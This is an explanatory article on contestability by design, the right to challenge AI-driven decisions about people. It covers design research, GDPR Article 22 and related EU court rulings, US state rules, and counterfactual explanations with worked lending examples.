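# Contestability by design: the right to challenge AI decisions

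## What it means to contest an AI decision

An AI decision system is contestable if the people it affects can challenge its decisions and have them changed. Contestability by design means building this in from the planning stage onward, instead of adding an appeal form once the system is running. The systems discussed here score, rank or classify people, and their output determines or influences decisions such as whether a bank lends, a school district renews a teacher's contract, or a platform takes down a post. The decision subject is the person a decision is about, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the system to decide.

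The idea of contestability developed in interaction design, the field that studies how people work with software. Lawyers adopted it soon afterwards, largely because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions. Designers and lawyers had different ideas of who would be contesting a decision, and both meanings remain in the literature.

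### The therapist and the score

*Designing contestability* (Hirsch, Merced and colleagues, 2017) proposes contestability as a principle for systems that evaluate human behaviour. It describes the design of CORE-MI, a tool that used machine learning to score therapists from recordings of their sessions. The tool was meant for training and assessment, but clinic managers could also see the scores, and the designers recognised that managers might use them against therapists, which would harm patients too. Some counsellors objected to being "judged by a machine".

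Contesting an AI decision takes more than the ability to override it. Suppose a therapist's patient arrives intoxicated. She adapts, as a good therapist should, but gets a low score from a tool that rates sessions on how closely they follow a set method. If all she can do is delete the score, her supervisor will see that she rejected it but can't tell whether she did so out of good judgement or wounded pride, and the next therapist who adapts in the same way will also get a low score. She needs to be able to see which parts of the session lowered the score, explain what the system failed to account for, and have whoever relies on the result take her explanation into account.

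Hirsch and colleagues proposed four strategies. Developers should release such a tool in phases, starting with expert users in settings that encourage feedback, and improve its accuracy between phases. They should make it legible, so that a therapist can break an overall score into its parts and see what each prediction is based on. They should train users in what the tool can and cannot do. They should also stay vigilant after release by giving users a way to question the system and record their disagreement, so that misuse and bias become visible across many cases.

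These are proposals from a design project, and the paper does not measure whether these features help therapists get more bad scores corrected. Members of the team also disclosed a stake in a company in this field, which gave them a commercial reason to want therapists to accept such tools. Neither limitation undermines the example of the intoxicated patient.

### Experts who argue with their tools

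The therapist in that example is unusual because she is both the expert who uses the system and the person it judges. Usually these are different people, as when a doctor uses the software and the result affects a patient.

In *Shaping Our Tools*, Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli (2019) argued that contestability serves health professionals who use clinical decision support better than transparency or explanation does. Clinical decision support is software that helps them make medical decisions. The chapter that grew out of this working paper (Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan, 2020) keeps the core of the argument and medical illustrations, but its main example is lawyers who use software to sort documents for litigation.

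Older expert systems used rules written by specialists, which other specialists could read and dispute. A machine-learning model derives its rules from data. The doctor often cannot inspect these rules, and they may change over time. Transparency, meaning access to the code and data, does not solve this, because even with full access a person cannot work out how some models reach their results. Explanations help more, but choosing what to include is difficult. If a model uses 500 features to sort patients into low, medium and high risk of breast cancer, a list of all 500 would tell the doctor nothing useful. An explanation has to select a few, and the ones that matter may differ from patient to patient.

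Kluttz and colleagues also object that explanations usually don't let the user respond within the system. A doctor who disagrees with a prediction after reading its explanation has to use a separate appeals process or a procedure for exceptions. In a contestable system, she could change an input and see how the prediction changes, or set the threshold for "high risk" herself, and developers could use her corrections to improve the model. US law already partly supports this approach. Congress told the Food and Drug Administration not to treat decision-support software as a medical device if, among other things, it lets professionals independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

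The contrast with explanation is less sharp than it sounds. Kluttz and colleagues offer LIME as one of the tools to start from, and LIME is itself a method of explanation, which approximates a model's behaviour around a single prediction. Their proposal combines explanation with a way to respond. They acknowledge that contestable design is "a research agenda, not a suite of settled techniques". Experts can also pass on their mistakes as easily as their knowledge, so somebody still has to check their corrections.

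### From the expert to the person affected

So far the patient has had no part in this. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) distinguishes "designing for contestability", which gives expert users an interactive system they can explore and correct, from "designing for contestation", which gives decision subjects the means to appeal and may not require any interaction with the model. Other writers use "contestability" for both, so when a system is described as contestable, readers should ask who can contest its decisions.

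The difference mattered in Houston, Texas, where the school district used a statistical method called EVAAS to evaluate teachers by their pupils' academic growth, and ended some teachers' contracts based on the results. The private company behind EVAAS treated its source code and methodology as trade secrets. As Lyons and colleagues recount, twelve teachers and their union argued successfully in court that this violated their right to due process, because without enough information they could not meaningfully challenge the loss of their jobs. A better interface for the district's staff would not have given the teachers that information.

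A formal right of appeal is also of little use if nobody answers. Lyons and colleagues cite Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users about content removal. The 230 who had appealed described missing instructions, silence after filing, and no access to a person. Another 245 had not appealed, some because they did not know how and some because they expected no reply.

In *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, Almada (2019) put the decision subject at the centre of the legal discussion. He begins with the right to human intervention under Article 22 of the GDPR, which lets a person ask a human to examine or change an automated decision. He finds this right weak, partly because its scope is uncertain. It might cover only decisions with no human involvement, or every decision that automated processing effectively shapes. The right may also fail in practice, since people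 often lack the information they need to use it, and the human reviewer may also be biased.

Almada proposes making the means of contesting a requirement at every stage of a system's life. People could then challenge how a system is built before anyone uses it (ex-ante contestation), as well as challenge a decision after it is made (ex-post contestation). His method for the early stage is participatory design, which an article from the University of Melbourne describes as involving the people a system is most likely to affect in designing it. In a case like Houston, teachers could have disputed whether growth in test results measures good teaching before the district had scored anyone. They could not have foreseen every wrong score, so a teacher with an unusual class would still need to challenge her own result afterwards.

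### Contesting as an exchange of reasons

*Put Dialectics into the Machine* (Sarra, 2020) argues that having a human look at the file again after a person objects is not enough to count as contesting the decision. The argument draws on a trap in the GDPR's wording. The right to contest applies only to a solely automated decision, one without meaningful human involvement. If someone asks for human intervention and receives it, the decision is no longer solely automated, and the company can reply that the right to contest has lapsed. If the person contests immediately instead, the company might handle the dispute with a second automated procedure, whose result the person may contest in turn. This can continue until the person asks for a human and so loses the right to contest.

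Sarra's solution starts from the history of the word "contest". In Roman legal procedure, the *litis contestatio* was when the parties called witnesses and fixed the terms of their dispute for a judge to decide. Contesting in this sense is "an articulate act of defense". The decision subject says what is wrong and brings arguments and evidence, the deployer has to answer them, and an impartial judgment ends the exchange. An employee who checks that the model ran correctly and confirms its output has intervened, but has not exchanged reasons with anyone. On Sarra's reading, contesting includes human intervention but goes beyond it. Sarra would preserve the right to contest when a human merely confirms the machine's result, because the machine's decision still stands.

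This is an interpretation, and Sarra acknowledges that neither the GDPR's recitals nor the official guidelines say precisely what contesting covers. It also sets a high standard, because the organisation that made the decision has to judge a complaint against itself, and it is hard to be impartial in that position. The University of Melbourne article warns that human review could be far too much work for a team of people. Lyons and colleagues offer a sensible reply by rejecting any single procedure for all decisions. A deleted post and a terminated contract can both deserve an answer, but they may not need the same hearing. Sarra's core point still applies to a short review, which can respond to the reason the person gave.

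### What contesting is not

Several neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with contesting.

- An explanation tells a person how or why a system reached a decision, whereas contesting asks for the decision to change.
- Recourse means changing one's circumstances to get a better decision next time, while accepting that the present one was correct.
- Human oversight means that someone watches over the system for the deployer, whether or not any decision subject objects.

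Explanation is the closest of these, because a person who doesn't know why a decision went against her can hardly argue that it was wrong. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025) reports wide agreement that explainability is a prerequisite for meaningful contesting. It is harder to say how much explanations help people challenge decisions, but the kind of explanation clearly matters. Sarra distinguishes the "how" from the "why", since even a complete description of the weights inside a neural network may give no reason why a particular applicant should be refused.

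To contest an AI decision is to challenge the decision already made, whereas to seek recourse is to try to get a different decision in future. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives the example of a job applicant who learns that one more internship would have taken him to the interview stage. He can seek recourse by doing another internship, and a future decision may be different. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) puts the same contrast in terms of truth. When a bank refuses a loan, an applicant who seeks recourse accepts that she would have failed to repay, and tries to become someone who would repay. An applicant who contests the refusal maintains that she would have repaid all along, so a deployer that advises her to raise her income has not addressed her objection.

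Contesting a decision also leaves the AI system in use. *The right to human decision* distinguishes a right to contest an AI decision before a human reviewer from a right to opt out of AI decision-making and a right to keep machines out of certain decisions. Someone who believes that no algorithm should sentence a defendant wants the third right, and a good appeals process will not satisfy them.

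### Why people should be able to contest

Writers defend the principle on the grounds of error correction, autonomy, procedural fairness and legitimacy, and these do not all support the same design.

The simplest reason to contest an AI decision is to correct an error. Models make mistakes, and the person affected often knows something the data left out, as the example of the therapist with the intoxicated patient shows. Freiesleben and colleagues base their whole account on the presumption that a decision may be wrong. This reason weakens as systems become more accurate. It also doesn't matter who finds the error, so if the doctor catches it, the patient need never know.

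To protect their autonomy, the patient does need to know. If a doctor corrects the score without telling them, the patient gets a better score but has no say in the matter. Huang and Grote argue that consequential decisions by opaque models impede people's agency, and that the right kind of knowledge can restore some of it. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* likewise treats the ability to challenge important decisions as a way to protect dignity and autonomy, whether a human or an algorithm made them.

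The same paper reports that the literature ties contestability to procedural justice, the fairness of the process rather than its result. Sarra describes this as a right to be heard, a right to bring evidence, and an impartial decision-maker. People are entitled to these even if they turn out to be wrong, so procedural justice is the best reason to offer a hearing where the error rate is low.

Sarra also argues from legitimacy. People may go along with automated decisions because the results are tolerable, even if nobody has offered them a reason they could share, and he argues that this acquiescence does not show that the arrangement is justified. Individual challenges can only partly address this concern. Huang and Grote hold that legitimacy depends on justifying the model as a whole, for everyone it might affect, and that developers and deployers bear the burden of showing it is reliable.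 Separate appeals may each be decided on their facts without anyone asking whether the deployer should be using the model at all. Similarly, Lyons and colleagues point out that discrimination may not show in any single case, and they would rather look for it with audits.

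## Which decisions the law lets people challenge

To contest an AI decision, a person needs a law that covers it, and most of these laws cover only some decisions. The main European provision is Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from assessing a person's behaviour by automated processing alone. A 1995 EU directive extended the idea beyond the courts, and the GDPR has applied it in its present form since May 2018.

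### How Article 22 works

Article 22 applies to a decision about a person if it is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects or affects the person "similarly significantly". Cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. "Similarly significantly" is harder to define, but the GDPR's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, give the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without human intervention.

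The text gives people a "right not to be subject to" such decisions, which might suggest that they have to object first. The EU's data protection authorities instead read it as a ban in their guidelines of 2017, and the EU Court of Justice has since taken the same view. A company therefore breaks the law by making such a decision, even if nobody complains, unless one of three exceptions applies:

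- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it.
- The person has explicitly consented.

The right to contest comes from paragraph 3, which covers only the contract and consent exceptions. Under those exceptions, the controller (the GDPR's term for the organisation responsible for the data) must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include "suitable measures" to protect people, but the article does not list them. A recital recommends a right to challenge the decision in every case, but recitals are not binding. This gap matters most for decisions by tax offices, benefit agencies and other public bodies, which are the most likely to rely on such a law.

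If no exception applies, the person can instead complain to a regulator or a court that the company should not have left the decision to a machine at all. Winning would establish that the company decided unlawfully, but not that she deserved the loan.

### When a human takes part

Because the article covers only decisions made solely by automated means, a company can avoid it by having an employee decide. But the 2017 guidelines require this human involvement to be meaningful, "not a token review", so the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result and should consider all the relevant data.

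If a loan officer signs whatever the scoring model recommends, her involvement is nominal and Article 22 still covers the refusals. It does not cover refusals by a colleague who reads each file, understands the score and sometimes overrides it, even when the score persuaded him. An applicant he turns down has no right under Article 22 to contest the refusal, but she can still ask the bank to correct inaccurate data under another part of the GDPR.

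She may not know which officer she had, because the refusal letter looks the same either way and only the bank knows how its staff use the scores. This is one reason Almada complains that the scope of the right is uncertain.

### When a credit score is itself a decision

On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice closed part of this gap in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit bureau that sells scores predicting whether people will repay. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

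The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bureau's client "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, perform or end a contract. Otherwise applicants would have no effective way to challenge the result, because the bureau could say that it had not decided anything and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. As Rijo notes, the ruling brought both credit bureaus and lenders within Article 22.

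The ruling also makes human involvement at the bank less of an obstacle to a challenge, because the applicant can contest the score itself. Its reach depends on what "draws strongly" means. The point was easy to decide in this case because, according to the German court that referred it, a low score almost always led to refusal. The Court set no threshold for a lender that weighs the score against income, savings and an interview.

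### What the company has to explain

Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court interpreted that phrase on 27 February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy enough. She asked how the assessment worked, but the agency cited trade secrecy.

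The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. Neither a copy of the algorithm nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. The Court tied this duty to explain to the right to contest in Article 22. An explanation that meets this standard may or may not reveal an error.

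A company can no longer refuse to answer simply by claiming a trade secret. It has to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's. Three months after the ruling, an Austrian court applied it and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide adequate information. The teachers in Houston had to go to court over a similar claim of secrecy.

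### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking the ban on solely automated decisions and for telling drivers too little about them. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that it is the second-largest fine in the GDPR's history. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, describes the case in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when they detected possible fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated accounts whose ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were inactive.

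The investigation began when a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, took complaints from 171 French drivers to the French regulator. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The case covers incidents between 2018 and 2022, and the EDPB notes that Uber has since stopped the violations.

Uber called the fine disproportionate. It told reporters that its current policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions, and that it no longer permanently deactivates accounts by automated means alone. Uber has appealed, and as of 8 October 2026 no court had given a final judgment.

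Even if the fine stands, it concerns how Uber made these decisions, not whether Uber was right about each driver. Some of the French drivers had lost access because Uber suspected them of taking detours to raise their fares. To clear their names, they would need someone to look at the trips and hear why they took those routes.

### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The proposal would replace the ban with a statement of when companies may make solely automated decisions. It would keep the contract, legal authorisation and consent conditions, along with the safeguards in paragraph 3.

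Under the 2017 guidelines, an automated decision is not "necessary" for a contract if the company has an effective and less intrusive alternative. The Commission's text would make a larger change here by letting an automated decision count as necessary even if a human could have made it. More people would then be lawfully subject to automated decisions, but they would have the right to contest them. For example, a bank that now has an officer look at each score might drop that step, and its applicants would lose a human decision but gain the right to challenge the automated one.

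The change may be dropped during the negotiations. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, had removed it from an early draft, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes the position's effects on the rules on personal data, AI training and cookies, and mentions no change to Article 22. In the European Parliament, a draft report from June largely kept the existing safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Parliament still had no agreed position on 25 October, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026), and talks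 between the institutions cannot start without one. The current Article 22 applies until they agree on a new text.

The United Kingdom has already moved in the Commission's direction. Since 5 February 2026, its version of the GDPR has allowed significant automated decisions as long as safeguards are in place, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

### Decisions that AI only informs

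The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 14 requires states to provide accessible and effective remedies when AI systems lead to human rights violations. When a system could significantly affect those rights, the people affected should get enough information to contest decisions "made or substantially informed by the use of the system". That wording, which avoids the word "solely", would cover the applicant whose loan officer read the whole file but was persuaded by the score.

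Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 14 also covers contesting the use of the system itself, "where relevant and appropriate". Article 15 adds that people must have effective procedural safeguards where an AI system significantly affects their human rights.

The treaty has a broad scope but gives individuals weak protection. It binds states, so an applicant refused by a bank cannot use it directly against the bank. States must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, but can choose how to address risks from the rest of the private sector. They must provide remedies only to the extent that their other international obligations require. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three by Council of Europe members, and it binds only the states that ratify it.

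Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of the role certain high-risk AI systems played in a decision that significantly affects them, but not a right to have the decision changed. The right to an explanation depends on the Act's rules for high-risk systems. An amendment has postponed the duties for those systems to 2 December 2027 at the earliest, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

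### Colorado and California

The US states of Colorado and California have rules on automated decisions that are due to apply from 1 January 2027. Colorado's governor signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* in May 2026 to replace a 2024 AI act that had never taken effect. California's privacy regulator issued its rules under the California Consumer Privacy Act. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) finds in *A view from DC* that the two states' rules have very different thresholds.

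California's rules resemble Article 22. They cover a system only if it substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the business uses its output without human involvement. Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Colorado's law applies when the output "materially influences" a decision, which means that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking applicants.

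California's rules would therefore not cover a refusal that the careful loan officer reviewed, but Colorado's might. The law firm ZwillGen points out that Colorado has no blanket exclusion for decisions that a human reviews. It adds that a deployer might still argue that the output did not materially influence the result because the reviewer used independent judgment.

| | Colorado | California |
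|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Deployers of any size, including nonprofits | Businesses above set levels of revenue or data use |
| Decisions covered | Education, jobs, housing, finance, health care, insurance, essential government services | Education, jobs, housing, finance, health care |
| What people can correct | Inaccurate personal data, but not scores, predictions or opinions | The rules on automated decisions add nothing to the general right to correct data |
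| Human review | After an adverse outcome, where "commercially reasonable" | An appeal to a human, unless the business offers an opt-out or an exception applies |
| Some exceptions | Content moderation, fraud prevention, many health-care organisations | Some tools for hiring, admissions, assigning work and setting pay |

Colorado's limit on correction lets an applicant fix a wrong income figure, but not demand a new score on the grounds that the model misjudged her. For that she needs human review, which the statute describes in more detail than the GDPR does. The reviewer must have training, the authority to override the decision, and enough information to understand the main factors behind the system's output. The reviewer must also consider the relevant primary evidence that is available and must not default to that output. The statute requires this review only "to the extent commercially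 reasonable", a phrase it does not define, so a deployer with many refusals might argue that reviewing them all would cost too much.

In California, a business must either let people opt out of an automated decision beforehand or let them appeal to a human who can overturn it. The business does not have to do either if it uses a tool only to assess how well someone would perform in a job or course, as long as the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A rejected job applicant may therefore have no one to appeal to, although in Colorado she could ask for a review.

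Colorado's law also has substantial exceptions. It excludes content moderation, so it doesn't help a person whose post a platform removes. Drivers in the position of Uber's might not benefit either. The law covers only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, which would leave out independent contractors, and it exempts activities relating to fraud prevention technology.

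People in Colorado also cannot sue under the new law if a deployer ignores a request for review. Only the Attorney General can enforce it, and until 2030 he must usually give a deployer 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. For the first budget year, the legislature gave his department $46,190, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post.

The Attorney General must also write rules to clarify some of the law's open terms. Under his draft of 6 October, an output would be presumed to have materially influenced a decision if it concerned the person, the decision-maker had reviewed it, and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that this confuses correlation with causation, since a reviewer may independently reach the same conclusion as the tool. But the deployer can rebut the presumption by showing that its reviewer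 reached the conclusion independently, which is easier for the deployer to prove than for the applicant to disprove. EPIC, a privacy group, objects instead that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility.

These rules were still proposals at a public hearing on 26 October, where business groups pressed for more time to comply (Law360, *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*). It is also unclear when anyone will enforce the law. Enforcement is suspended after the AI company xAI sued in April over the 2024 act, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). Zweifel-Keegan, writing on 20 November, still gave 1 January as the compliance date. The Attorney General has said he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while deployers adjust, according to Crenshaw.

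## What a person needs to know to show that a decision is wrong

An applicant rejected by a bank usually knows only the outcome, while the bank has the data, the model and the reasons for using them. Much of the work on closing this gap starts from the counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest change in a person's data that would have changed the decision.

### Finding the smallest change

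In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling people what would have changed a decision, so that they could understand it, contest it, or get a better one next time. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earns £30,000 and would have approved it if she earned £45,000. She learns how the result depends on facts about her, but not the inner workings of the model, which may have millions of parameters.

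To find the statement, a computer searches for the altered data x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual data, x′ is the altered data, and f is the model, so f(x′) is the model's result for the altered data. The result she wanted is y′. The squared term is zero if f(x′) equals y′ and grows as they get further apart. The distance d(x, x′) measures how much the data has changed. The weight λ sets how much the squared term counts relative to the distance, and the search raises λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

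Income and missed payments are measured in different units, so the distance needs a common scale. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by its median absolute deviation, which is how far a typical person's value lies from the middle value, and add up the results. Minimizing this sum tends to change only a few features, which keeps the explanation short.

In an invented example, a bank scores applicants by taking their income in thousands and subtracting 12 for each missed payment. It lends if the score is at least 20. An applicant with an income of 36,000 and two missed payments scores 12, so the bank refuses her. She would have got the loan with an income of 44,000 (a score of 20) or with one fewer missed payment (a score of 24).

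"Earn 44" is recourse, because it shows her how to get a better decision in future. She cannot undo a missed payment, but if the bank tells her about it, she knows which entries to check. If one of them is false, perhaps because it belongs to another customer with the same name, she has grounds to challenge the decision, since the bank's own formula gives her 24 once the bank removes the entry.

Whether she hears about the missed payments depends on how the bank measures distance. Suppose f is 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal, so either change gets her the loan, and suppose missed payments have a median absolute deviation of 1. If the median absolute deviation of income is 10, the rise from 36 to 44 has a distance of 0.8, which is less than the distance of 1 for a missed payment, and the bank tells her to earn more. If it is 5, the rise has a distance of 1.6, and the bank tells her about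 the missed payment instead. Wachter and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that several different counterfactuals will often help more than the single closest one.

Counterfactuals can also expose discrimination. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. For one Black student, the smallest change that would have led the network to predict an average grade was to raise the exam score from 28 to 33.5 and change the student's race to white. Students can't change their race, but evidence that the prediction depended on it would be a strong ground for a challenge.

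"Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" (2017) found no explicit link in the GDPR between explaining a decision and contesting it, though the Court of Justice has since linked the two in Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The paper also noted that a company need not say which records most influenced a decision, so a person looking for a mistake might have to check tens of thousands of entries. A counterfactual narrows that search by stating what would have had to be different for the decision to change.

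### Errors in the data, the model and the rule

Now suppose that both missed payments in the invented example are real, but that they were late because the bank's own system held them up. The applicant can change her income or the number of missed payments as often as she likes, and the formula will return the same scores as before. Neither input records whose fault the delay was, so no change to them will reveal the injustice. A decision can be wrong in at least three ways:

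- **The data is wrong.** The bank has recorded a missed payment that never happened.
- **The model is wrong.** The record is accurate, but the model misjudges what it implies. If most people with an income of 36 and two missed payments repay their loans, subtracting 12 for each payment is too harsh.
- **The rule is wrong.** The record is accurate and the model may predict well, but the bank should not be deciding this way, for instance by holding its own delays against its customers.

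To find a data error, the applicant mainly needs to see her record. To show a model error, she needs evidence about what happened to similar people or how other models would have judged her, which usually only the bank has. To show an error in the rule, she needs an argument about what the bank may fairly count against someone.

### Evidence that should overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues formally define the first two kinds of error. Let y be 1 if an applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. A decision is "normatively correct" if it matches y. The bank cannot observe y in advance, so it has to rely on the probability of repayment. The "epistemically correct" decision is to lend when p(x) > τ, where p(x) is the true probability of repayment for someone with the applicant's true features x, and τ is the bank's threshold. The bank actually lends when p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is its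 model's estimate of p and x̃ is the data it has on file.

A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from y, and epistemically contestable if it differs from what p(x) warrants. A data error is a gap between x̃ and x, and a model error is a gap between p̂ and p. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out errors in the rule. They hold the bank to its own standards because most disputes end in negotiation, and a bank committed to those standards should accept evidence that it has failed to meet them. A decision can therefore be normatively correct without being fair. For example, refusing the applicant whose payments the bank delayed counts as normatively correct if she would in fact default.

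Their main negative result is that common explanations can show that a model makes an error somewhere near a person's case, but not that the error is in the case itself. They trained a model on German credit data and found a refused applicant who would have been approved if she had asked to borrow 1,382 instead of 1,344. Such similar requests should get the same answer, so the model must be wrong about one of them. But the mistake may be approving the larger loan, in which case the refusal was right.

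In a simplified version of their proof, each applicant has a single feature between 0 and 1 that equals her true probability of repaying, and the threshold for a loan is 0.5. The model mistakenly doubles probabilities below 0.5. It estimates 0.4 for an applicant at 0.2 and refuses her, but estimates 0.52 for an applicant at 0.26 and accepts her. The first applicant can point to the second as someone almost identical who got a loan, but the bank should have refused them both. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for LIME and for Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which a model nearly always gives the same answer.

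They then identify three kinds of evidence that can justify changing a decision.

The most technical kind of evidence is disagreement between equally accurate models. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers a computer starts from, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but give different answers for an individual. If a model refuses an applicant a loan, and 30 per cent of equally accurate models would lend to her while 70 per cent would refuse, then at least 30 per cent of those models must be wrong about her, whichever answer is right. Her refusal therefore depended partly on chance, which is a good reason for a person to look at her case. This doesn't mean the refusal has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, because the 30 per cent minimum applies to a model picked at random, and hers is already known to have refused.

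A person can also show that a decision is wrong if correcting a false entry in her data changes the result. To find out whether it does, she needs to see her data and try corrected values in the model. A bank that relied on the model to refuse her can hardly object that the model is unreliable.

Finally, a person can challenge a decision with relevant evidence that the model never considered. If software flags a student's work as cheating, the student could produce drafts and a version history. The applicant could show that the bank caused her late payments, which would make those payments weaker evidence that she will default. If the bank replies that customers in her position still default more often, she again has to argue about the rule.

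Freiesleben and colleagues support the use of extra evidence with a proof that ideal models make no more wrong decisions, on average, when they have more features. For the number of wrong decisions, this holds in general only if the decision threshold is one half. A bank that demands a 90 per cent chance of repayment knowingly refuses many people who would repay, and better information can lead it to refuse more of them. The bank also has no model for weighing a letter about delayed payments, so the applicant has to persuade someone that the letter matters.

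### Enough to start a review

Huang and Grote define contestability more narrowly, as giving a layperson information on which she can base a demand to revoke a particular past decision. Revoking includes reviewing, correcting or rerunning the decision. The information only has to show a possibility of error serious enough to trigger a review. By this standard, the applicant who would have got a loan by asking for 38 more may have all she needs, even though she has not shown that the refusal was wrong.

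Even so, Huang and Grote are pessimistic about counterfactuals as companies now provide them. Many counterfactuals are true of the same decision, so the deployer can choose to provide one that doesn't harm its own interests. Counterfactuals that help with recourse involve things people can change, but revealing discrimination usually requires counterfactuals about things they can't, such as race or age. Checking one characteristic at a time may also not be enough. A model might refuse a woman of colour an interview, and still refuse her if she were a white woman or a man of colour, but accept her if she were a white man. The number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of characteristics.

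People may also need expert knowledge to recognise a useful counterfactual. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue. If he were not vegan, it would not have made that prediction. The pattern is reasonable in general, because vegan diets often contain less iron. But it does not fit Yaojun, who has thalassemia, a blood condition that tends to leave him with too much iron. He can argue this only if he knows how diet, iron and his condition are connected. For a simple data error, such as a wrong debt figure, Huang and Grote recommend asking the applicant to check her record, which is more reliable than hoping that the right counterfactual will reveal the error.

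Their remedy is to let people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the field and the system.

### Testing the system with altered inputs

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes a legal right to test the system that made a decision. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, a person could ask for access to a test version of the system, submit altered inputs and see how the score changes. The deployer would have to provide the same version of the model that made the decision. Suppose Maria, who is 58, scores 0.42 when she needs 0.60 for an interview. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71. This would give her grounds for appeal, though not proof of age discrimination, and the employer would have to justify the difference.

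Stewart reviewed 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025 to see whether access to evidence matters. Of the 120 cases that had ended, people with at least some access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, and those without any succeeded in 1 of 11. Success included settlements of at least $50,000 and formal findings by regulators. In one successful case, the US agency that enforces laws against employment discrimination used patterns in a hiring system's output to show that the system was filtering out older applicants, and obtained a $365,000 settlement. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, could not find out how a risk score used at his sentencing weighed its inputs, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the score's use in 2016.

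The gap is large, but it does not show that access caused people to win, and Stewart does not claim it does. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and people with strong cases are more likely to obtain evidence. The coding adds to this problem. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the plaintiffs could make a specific, testable claim about the system, which people with strong cases are more likely to be able to do. One person coded every case, and the number of defeats without access is 10 in one table and 12 in another. Access was also not always enough to win. Six cases against online platforms failed despite being coded as having full access, because a US law known as Section 230 shields platforms from many claims over what their users post.

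None of these figures test the proposed procedure, because the evidence came from sources such as court disclosure, regulators and published statistics. The procedure also would not help the applicant whose bank delayed her payments, because the system has no input for who was at fault.

### Trade secrets and gaming

Companies object that explanations and tests could reveal their models. Wachter and colleagues reply that a counterfactual explanation reveals only how a few facts affected one decision, not the algorithm or anyone else's data. This reply is weaker for repeated tests, because people could use many queries to reconstruct a model or infer sensitive information. Huang and Grote acknowledge this risk and accept a limit on queries, even though it makes useful evidence harder to find.

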